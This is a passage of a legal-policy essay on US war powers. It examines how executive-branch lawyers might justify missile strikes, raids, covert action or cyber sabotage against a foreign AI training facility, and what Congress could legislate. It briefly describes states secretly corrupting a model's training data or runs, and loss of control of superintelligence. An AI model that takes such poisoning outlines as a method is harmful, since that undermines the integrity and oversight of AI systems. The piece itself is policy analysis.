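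The newsletter expects a veto and sees value in one, because the president would have to defend his claim openly and nobody could later say that Congress had agreed. Its definition of hostilities is less satisfactory, because it requires "substantial or intensive" planned fighting, a risk of American casualties and a potential for escalation. Executive branch lawyers have used the last two features to exclude one-sided air campaigns, and the boat strikes would probably fall outside the definition. The 2021 bill's definition is harder to evade, but it would also require votes on many small engagements, which is one reason presidents of both parties would resist it.

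### Do the lawyers restrain presidents?

Goldsmith doubts the assumption behind all of these proposals, that better law would change what presidents do. On the day the Iran war began, he wrote in Executive Functions that he had seen OLC's limit on the nature, scope and duration of an operation "only in opinions justifying force", and knew of no case in which anyone had invoked it to deny a president the power to use force. In his view, the debate about legality also helps Congress avoid responsibility, because members can complain about the president's lawyers instead of using the powers they have.

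The opposing view is that legal review limits operations before OLC writes an opinion. A lawyer who sees a problem tells the planners, who drop a target or shorten the operation, and OLC then approves what is left. Officers and officials want OLC's protection, the "golden shield", before they act, so this advice should be hard to ignore. Some evidence supports this view. Engel listed the precautions that kept the 2018 Syria strikes narrow, and Krass relied on Obama's commitment not to send ground troops to Libya. But presidents also have political reasons to avoid casualties and long wars, and OLC built its test largely from operations that presidents had already chosen to keep small, so the fact that a small operation passes the test is not evidence that the test kept it small.

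Refusals would be better evidence, but they are rarely visible. OLC often advises orally, and an agency that hears an unfavorable answer may withdraw its request before anyone writes an opinion. When a president does go ahead, his lawyers have a reason to record why he could. The published opinions are therefore a sample of approvals, and their uniformity is weak evidence of how often lawyers said no. This weakens Goldsmith's argument somewhat, although he ran OLC and knows more of its unpublished history than most critics. It does not help the other side much either, because nobody can count unrecorded refusals.

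The best-documented refusal involving force is Krass and Johnson's advice against bombing Libya past the deadline. The public learned of it only because officials talked to Savage, and Obama followed other lawyers who said the bombing could continue. When he asked Congress about Syria in 2013, his lawyers had told him only that a vote was prudent. Justice Department officials did force a change to George W. Bush's surveillance program when they prepared to resign over it. That dispute was not about a use of force, but it suggests that lawyers' power to restrain a president depends on what they are willing to do if he ignores them.

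The Iran war is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that legal review keeps operations small. If OLC's test could stop any operation in advance, this one should have been a candidate. Lawyers may have objected in private, or nobody may have asked them in time, but the review did not prevent the largest unauthorized American war since Korea. The evidence from earlier, smaller operations is consistent with lawyers influencing targets, timing and the public justification, which can save lives and avoid a wider war. But it gives little reason to expect lawyers to stop a president who has decided to use force.

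## A strike on a foreign AI facility: how the lawyers could reason

Nothing public suggests that anyone has asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) whether a president may attack a foreign data center where engineers are training a dangerous AI system. If a president did ask, the answer would probably matter more than any later vote in Congress or lawsuit, because neither could come in time to stop a missile strike that lasts one night.

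### Proposals to sabotage or attack AI projects

The best-known case for threatening such attacks is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that great powers will not let one another build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A country could use such a system to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everybody. The three expect states to sabotage any project that comes close, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

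Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating steps a state could take, starting with spying and then covert sabotage, such as corrupting the data or software used to train a model. Next come open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on data centers or their power plants, and finally attacks on many data centers at once or threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary" because quieter methods should work. But they include them in the threat, and they note that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff and says it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and had the means to sabotage it.

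In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a national security official under Obama. It recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might try to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. The report also discusses military strikes, which Stokes calls the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*. Joe Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) overstates the proposed exercise by presenting it as a plan to bomb China's data centers.

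On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iranian state media said Iran targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

No published analysis appears to address whether US domestic law would let a president order such a strike without Congress. The closest is a University of Chicago Legal Forum article, *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, which examines how OLC's reasoning would apply to a conflict with China or Russia. Any answer about an AI facility is therefore an inference from OLC's opinions on other targets, and an actual OLC opinion would also depend on secret intelligence.

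### One night of missiles

Suppose American ships fire forty cruise missiles at a data center and the power station that supplies it. The missiles land within ten minutes, at 4 a.m., when few people are at work. No American enters the country, and the president announces that the operation is over. The April 2018 attack on Syria used 105 missiles, more than twice as many.

The lawyers would first look for a statute authorizing the strike, which would settle most of the other questions, but they would not find one. The 2001 AUMF covers the groups behind the September 11 attacks and those that joined their fight, so it would apply only if one of them ran the data center. Congress has repealed the 2002 AUMF, and its laws on military cyber operations do not cover missiles. Section 8 of the War Powers Resolution bars lawyers from inferring authorization from a defense budget or a treaty with an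 ally.

That leaves the president's Article II authority. OLC's broadest published claim about using this authority before an attack is in a 2001 opinion. *The President's Constitutional Authority to Conduct Military Operations Against Terrorists* says the president may use force "preemptively" against terrorist organizations and the states that support them. The opinion concerns terrorism, so it would help only if the AI project had some connection to a terrorist group. Otherwise, the lawyers would turn to the two-part test.

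### Finding a national interest

The first part of the test, an important national interest, would probably be easy to meet. If officials believed that the system could help someone make biological weapons or disable the American power grid, OLC could cite the protection of Americans, the oldest interest on its list. It could cite the same interest if officials feared that the developers would lose control of the system, since that would endanger Americans everywhere. OLC could also cite regional stability and the defense of allies.

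The Venezuela opinion gives a cautious lawyer one reason to hesitate. In it, T. Elliot Gaiser conceded that the threat from Venezuela did not justify attacking the country itself, partly because no attack on the United States seemed close. An AI model still in training is further from use than a finished missile. The government could answer that the potential harm is far greater, but its case would then depend on a forecast about a technology experts disagree about.

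Steven Engel's opinion on Syria is the closest precedent, because one of the targets was a research center and Engel accepted that the United States had an interest in stopping the proliferation of chemical weapons. But Syria had used chemical weapons on civilians a week before the strikes, and the United States had ratified a treaty that banned developing them. No comparable treaty bans training a powerful AI model. If the AI system had not yet hurt anyone, there would also be no attack for the Security Council or anyone else to condemn.

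Another difficulty is that a data center may also serve civilians. Syria's government used its research center to develop weapons, but a data center may train a dangerous model in one hall and host hospital records or a shopping website in the next. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) argues that a commercial data center supporting military AI may qualify as a lawful military target in some circumstances. A strike on the data center's power station is harder to justify if the station also supplies homes.

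Whether the target is military would also matter in domestic law because, as with the boat strikes, the exemption from the murder statutes would depend on the law of armed conflict. If the missiles killed technicians at a purely civilian site, that exemption might not apply, and OLC's approval would be less secure protection for the people who carried out the strike. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that only run consumer services, and suggest inspections as one way to do it. Without inspections, a president would have to rely on intelligence to tell them apart.

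Proof that a foreign army was paying for the training, or planned to use the model for cyberattacks, would strengthen the comparison with weapons facilities by making the data center look more like the Syrian research center. The proof would need to come from a better source than the attacker's own statement, which is all that Brookings reports about Iran's reasons for hitting the facility in Bahrain.

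Evidence of an imminent attack would help the lawyers most, because hardly anyone doubts that a president may defend the country without waiting for a vote. But it would be hard to get. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe. Even if analysts knew that a model would finish training next month and give its owner a new capability, they would still need evidence that the owner meant to attack. A lawyer could reply that once a hostile state has superintelligence, it will be too late to stop it. That argument has some force, but it would justify almost any preventive strike as self-defense, since a government can always say that its rival will be harder to stop later.

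The president could also point to a declared emergency, as Engel did for chemical weapons. In August 2023, President Biden declared one over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, to restrict American investment in Chinese companies. The declaration shows that the government took the danger seriously before any crisis, but it is weak evidence of a power to bomb, because a president can declare an emergency without Congress.

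In an honest opinion, the lawyers would have to acknowledge these differences. They could still approve the strike, because Caroline Krass's Libya opinion requires only that the president could reasonably find an important interest. It is harder to determine whether the strike would be a war.

### Against a country that cannot hit back

The first case is a strike on a country with no long-range missiles, no powerful ally and few American troops within reach. OLC's precedents strongly favor the president on the second part of the test. The operation has two targets and a narrow aim, puts no ground troops at risk and ends in minutes. It is smaller than the 2018 attack on Syria and less dangerous than the June 2025 strikes on Iran, because Iran could and did fire back at American bases.

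To keep the risk of escalation low, the planners could copy the precautions Engel listed for Syria. They would also need to find out who owned the computers. A data center in a small country may belong to a company from a much stronger one, or such a company may be training a model there. Engel considered how Russia and Iran might respond to an attack on Syria, so OLC would have to consider how the owner's government might respond, as well as the host's.

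Even a weak country can retaliate away from the battlefield, as Libya did with the 1988 airliner bombing. OLC has never explained how its lawyers should weigh an attack that may come years later. The office would probably ask officials whether they expected such an attack and accept a confident answer.

Critics would reject the test itself, as they did over Libya and Syria. In a CNN report carried by ABC17 News, a former senior official said that Trump was "clearly well within" his Article II powers when he struck Iran in June 2025, while another person thought the operation was large enough to count as a war. A strike of forty missiles on a weaker country would divide people in the same way, but OLC would have little difficulty approving it.

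### The same missiles against China

Now suppose the data center is in western China. The number of missiles, the targets, the ten minutes and the president's promise to stop are all the same. If OLC looked only at the size and length of the American attack, it would have to give the same answer.

But OLC also considers how a conflict might escalate after a strike, as Engel did over Syria. China has missiles that can hit American bases and ships across the western Pacific, and nuclear missiles that can reach the United States. Its leaders would have minutes to decide what was coming. They could not be sure that the warheads were conventional, or that no more missiles would follow the first forty.

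Some of Engel's precautions would still help. A remote site would reduce civilian deaths, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities. But planners in Syria could avoid Russian soldiers because Russia was not the target, whereas here the target would be the nuclear power itself. Washington could use a communication channel to tell Beijing that no more missiles were coming, but that could not make an attack on Chinese territory acceptable. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, but that is far short of an agreement on how to handle an attack.

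Two legal analyses suggest that the president would need Congress's approval to strike a Chinese data center. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* concludes that the standard of anticipated nature, scope and duration would probably be "far more constraining" against a major power, even for limited military actions. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, considered an American strike on Russia in response to a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. It concluded that the president would need authorization from Congress unless Russia had attacked, or was about to attack, the United States, its forces or its NATO allies. Its reasons were that the strike would be discretionary and could escalate massively. Both reasons also apply to a strike on a Chinese data center, and China would have done much less to provoke it than Russia in that scenario.

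A lawyer who wanted to approve the strike would still have arguments for it. Engel wrote that "some risk of escalation" does not make an operation a war, and he set no threshold. Officials might tell OLC that China would protest but not respond with force. Gaiser counted the absence of a contingency plan in the president's favor, and he left it to the president to decide whether the Venezuela raid was a war. An opinion that combined these points could conclude that the president "could reasonably" expect the operation to end in one night without an armed response from China.

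The disagreement would be about whether OLC considers how bad a war would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose officials put the chance of a serious military response at 50 percent for the weak country and 5 percent for China. If only likelihood matters, a strike on China is easier to authorize without Congress. But the weak country might respond by firing a few rockets at an American base, while China's response could begin a nuclear war.

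The severity of a possible escalation should count, even under OLC's own precedents. Krass's standard covers significant risk to American personnel, and a 5 percent chance of a nuclear exchange is a significant risk to them and to everyone else. Dellinger worried that sending ground troops could leave Congress with no real choice about whether to continue a war, and missiles landing in China could leave it in that position within an hour. If severity counts, the strike would probably be a war in the constitutional sense, although OLC has never had to reach that conclusion.

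The president's lawyers might then try to avoid the test. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* discusses several arguments they could revive or adapt, including an exclusive presidential power of self-defense, duties under defense treaties, and prerogative, the idea that a president may go beyond the law in an emergency. The self-defense argument would require evidence that an attack was coming. The treaty argument would be weak unless China was threatening an ally. A president who relied on prerogative would concede that ordinary law did not permit the strike.

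The article also shows how quickly the executive branch's view can change when officials think the danger has grown. In 1948 an internal Justice Department memorandum considered whether the president could send troops to Palestine without a vote in Congress. It concluded that he could protect American lives and property there, but that doing more would go "considerably beyond existing precedents". Two years later, after the Soviet Union had tested a nuclear weapon and communists had taken power in China, President Truman went to war in Korea. His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, sent Congress a memorandum that listed 85 earlier military actions and claimed that the president had a general power to use force to protect American foreign policy. A president who feared Chinese superintelligence would put similar pressure on his lawyers.

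Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. OLC's lawyers might not mention this episode, because they give weight to what presidents did and tend to leave out actions that presidents decided against.

### Hostilities and the report to Congress

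The president would first have to consult Congress if possible. A president planning to strike a data center would usually have days or weeks to consult, but might call a few leaders an hour beforehand and say that secrecy made fuller consultation impossible.

If the missiles land at 4 a.m. on a Monday, the 48-hour report to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate is due by 4 a.m. on Wednesday. Lawyers could argue that an attack on the weak country requires no report, because the ships stayed in international waters and nobody exchanged fire with them. The 2023 amendment on reporting makes that a poor argument, and Trump reported both of his missile strikes on Syria.

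The president's report to Congress on a strike might say very little about the law. In March 2026, Trump told Congress that he had attacked Iran partly "in collective self-defense of our regional allies" and under his authority "to conduct United States foreign relations", as quoted in Lawfare. A president could use either phrase to defend a strike on a data center without explaining why an AI system justified force.

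The 60-day clock would hardly matter after a single strike on the weak country if the fighting had stopped, because the president would have nothing left to end by the deadline. Against China, American forces would face a serious risk of hostile fire from the moment of the attack. That risk meets the executive branch's own 1975 definition of imminent hostilities, so the clock would start even if China waited a week to respond. If China responded, a 60-day deadline would be of little use, because the most important decisions would come in the first hours.

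| Question | Country with little means to retaliate | China |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statute authorize the strike? | No | No |
| Is there an important national interest? | Probably, because OLC defers to the president | Probably, for the same reason |
| How large is the American attack? | Forty missiles in ten minutes | Forty missiles in ten minutes |
| What could follow? | Terrorism, or a response by a foreign owner | Attacks on American forces, and possibly nuclear war |
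| Is it war in the constitutional sense? | Probably not, under OLC's precedents | Probably, if severity counts |
| Are there hostilities? | The executive branch might deny it | Yes, or they are imminent |
| Is a report due within 48 hours? | Yes | Yes |

### If the computers can be replaced

A single night of strikes, which the example has assumed so far, may not be enough. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment facilities. AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of facilities around the world. Engineers may copy a model to another site before the missiles arrive, and a developer with money can rent or buy more chips.

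A second attack might also have to be larger than the first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and would push a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. They think this makes the option unattractive, but a government that has just lost a data center to missiles may build one anyway. Cruise missiles would do little damage to a deeply buried site. The United States might need bombers carrying very heavy bombs, as it did against the Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow, and their crews would have to fly over the country.

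An AI project, like Iran's nuclear program, could recover after a strike. If the president intends to attack whenever it does, OLC should assess a campaign with no end date rather than a single strike. Three ten-minute attacks, eighteen months apart, would spread half an hour of bombing over three years. Calling each a new operation would repeat the approach presidents have used to restart the 60-day clock. Space War quotes a warning that "a military strike on Iran every six months to two years" would not solve the problem in the long term.

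MAIM works as a policy only if rivals believe that the United States will strike again whenever they rebuild. But the more convincing that threat is, the harder it is to tell OLC that the operation will be short. A president could say publicly that he will attack any future project and tell his lawyers privately that he has decided on only one strike. The lawyers should ask which statement is true, because Engel and Krass both relied on presidents' public commitments when they judged how far an operation would go.

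### Sabotage by computer

A president might prefer to damage the project without an explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so its developers may not realize that an attacker has corrupted it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and American ones on North Korea's, as examples of sabotage. Wilkins quotes Stokes as saying that a cyberattack on an AGI project "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

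*Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, is the main statute on such operations. In it, Congress directs the secretary of defense to prepare for cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized", to conduct them in defense of the United States and its allies. Congress also affirms that these include operations "short of hostilities", as the War Powers Resolution uses the word. But the section doesn't authorize any specific operation or change the War Powers Resolution, so the authorization has to come from somewhere else, usually the president.

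Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel in Trump's first term, explained in a March 2020 speech how the department's lawyers review military cyber operations (Ney 2020, *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*). He said they first ask who has authority to order the operation, as they would for any other military operation. He described the president's Article II power in the terms of OLC's two-part test. He added that the president need not rely on that power alone, because Congress has expressed support for military cyber operations in several statutes.

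The statutes strengthen the president's position, but they keep some of the limits that apply to missile strikes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a 2012 defense law subjects offensive cyber operations to the same legal regimes as physical attacks, including the War Powers Resolution. A cyberattack that blacked out a Chinese city could therefore raise the same question about war as a missile attack on the city's power station. Corrupting a training run would be much easier to defend, because it would kill nobody and might never be discovered.

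A 2022 provision comes closest to authorizing an attack on a foreign AI project, though it covers only cyber operations. If the president finds an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks by a foreign power against the government or critical infrastructure, he may order the military to operate in foreign cyberspace to deter those attacks or defend against them. Sabotaging an AI system that Chinese hackers were using in such a campaign would fit the text fairly well, but sabotaging a civilian laboratory because its next model might be dangerous would not.

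Congress usually learns of military cyber operations afterwards. Under section 395 of title 10, the secretary of defense must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive" operation. The definition covers an operation against a country with which the United States is not in hostilities, if planners see at least a medium risk of political retaliation, unwanted detection or effects on bystanders. Sabotaging a leading Chinese laboratory would almost certainly qualify. The same committees hear about other cyber operations in quarterly briefings.

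### Covert action

The president could instead assign the strike to the CIA. Section 503 of the National Security Act, 50 U.S.C. 3093, governs covert action, meaning activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours.

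The intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may limit notice to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees in a timely way and explain the delay. The War Powers Resolution applies only to the armed forces, so sabotage by CIA officers or their agents would not require a 48-hour report.

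The same statute says that a finding cannot authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or another federal law, so it does not enlarge the president's constitutional power. If destroying a data center in China would be a war that only Congress can approve, the president could not make it lawful by using hidden explosives and denying responsibility. Secrecy might lower the risk of escalation for a while, since Chinese leaders would not have to respond if they thought the explosion was an accident. If they discovered that the United States had caused it, the risk could return at a time Washington had not chosen.

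The president can choose which congressional committees to tell about a cyber operation, and when, by assigning it to the military or the CIA. Section 394 classifies clandestine military cyber operations as "traditional military activity", which is exempt from the covert action statute's rules. If the military corrupts the training run, the president needs no finding, and the defense committees learn about it within two days. If the CIA does it, the intelligence committees should learn about it beforehand, and section 395 does not require anyone to tell the defense committees. Members who learn in advance can object privately or threaten the program's funding, but they cannot discuss it in public or force a vote.

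### A raid

American troops could also try to capture the project's researchers or seize its chips and the files that contain the model. A president could cite Gaiser's Venezuela opinion to argue for this if an American grand jury has charged someone at the site with a crime. An engineer might face such charges for smuggling restricted chips or stealing an American company's trade secrets, but probably not for training a powerful model for a foreign employer.

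The law enforcement argument also would not cover the whole mission. It might allow troops to break down a door to reach a suspect, but destroying thousands of computers is not part of an arrest. The president would need another national interest to justify that, and would lose the advantage of describing the raid as police work.

A raid is the hardest option to defend under the second part of OLC's test, because it puts troops on the ground. Against the weak country, OLC could compare a short raid to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Inside China, the troops would face a large modern army, and if an American team were lost or captured, the president could have to choose between abandoning it and fighting a nuclear power.

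| Method | Main domestic authority | Who in Congress is told | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike | Article II | The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore | Within 48 hours, with consultation beforehand if possible |
| Military cyber operation | Article II, supported by cyber statutes | The defense committees | Within 48 hours afterwards if sensitive, otherwise quarterly |
| Covert action | Article II, with a presidential finding | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Normally beforehand |
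| Raid by troops | Article II, perhaps with an indictment | As for a missile strike | As for a missile strike |

### What Congress could enact beforehand

Congress could pass a statute authorizing strikes on certain AI facilities before a crisis. OLC would then not have to decide whether a strike was too small to be a war, and the 60-day clock would not apply. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* argues that working with Congress, including by getting authorization in advance, is legally and politically better than making new claims of presidential power.

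Authorization could also make an American threat more believable. The article draws on law professor Matthew Waxman, who argues that a threat of force works better when the other side thinks the leader has legal authority to carry it out. This is the strongest argument for Congress to authorize force early if it wants MAIM to deter anyone. But a public law permitting attacks on Chinese data centers might convince Beijing that an attack was coming and lead it to hide or bury its most important projects.

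If Congress authorized a strike, the wording would matter a great deal. In 1964 the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution let President Johnson take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and "prevent further aggression" in Southeast Asia. As the war spread, some members of Congress complained that it had gone beyond the resolution, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) recounts. Johnson answered that he would have had the power to fight without the resolution. An authorization to prevent "dangerous AI" would invite the same dispute, since almost any advanced AI laboratory could fit the phrase.

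Congress has written narrower laws, including one in 2023 that allowed military cyber operations against Mexican criminal organizations engaged in specific kinds of smuggling and trafficking across the border. A law on AI facilities could define the dangerous activity in similar detail and require the president to find that diplomacy and sabotage would not work. It could exclude strikes on countries with nuclear weapons, so that a strike on China would need a separate vote. It could also expire after a year or two.

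Congress could also forbid such strikes. It would do best to put the ban in a defense spending bill, which a president is reluctant to veto, and to pass it before an attack, because stopping a war already under way would take two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Drafters should make the ban specific, because OLC holds that the president's power exists, in Krass's words, "at least insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it". OLC has dismissed section 2(c) of the War Powers Resolution as a policy statement, so another general declaration about Congress's role would probably change nothing.

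A more effective clause would bar spending on a physical attack on computing facilities, or on the power plants that supply them, in a country with nuclear weapons, unless Congress has authorized the attack or the president is repelling an attack on the United States. It names power plants because OLC could otherwise approve a strike on one. This wording would still let the president use cyberattacks for sabotage, which may be a sensible compromise.

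A president determined to strike would have two replies. His lawyers could say that he was repelling an attack, and stretch that exception to cover a model that might later be used in one. Or they could rely on the words "at least" and argue that some power survives even a specific ban. The 2001 opinion concluded that no statute could limit the president's decisions on how to respond to a terrorist threat. The Supreme Court's 1804 ruling against a navy captain in *Little v. Barreme* counts against that conclusion, as does Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion in the steel seizure case, in which he wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. An OLC lawyer would have to address both before promising officers that they could safely obey the order.

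Congress could take the smaller step of extending the covert action notice rule to missile strikes. The president would then have to tell the eight congressional leaders before attacking an AI facility, unless an attack on the United States had already begun. The president could still ignore their advice, but the leaders could ask how the executive branch's lawyers had estimated China's response while there was still time to change the plan.

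Members of Congress should also be careful with resolutions that only express alarm. After the June 2025 strikes on Iran, The Daily Signal's *Trump Didn't Need Congressional Approval for Iran Strike* defended Trump's decision by citing a House resolution on the danger of a nuclear-armed Iran, although the resolution was not a law and had not authorized an attack. If Congress declares that it will never accept a hostile superintelligence, it should add that the declaration does not authorize force.
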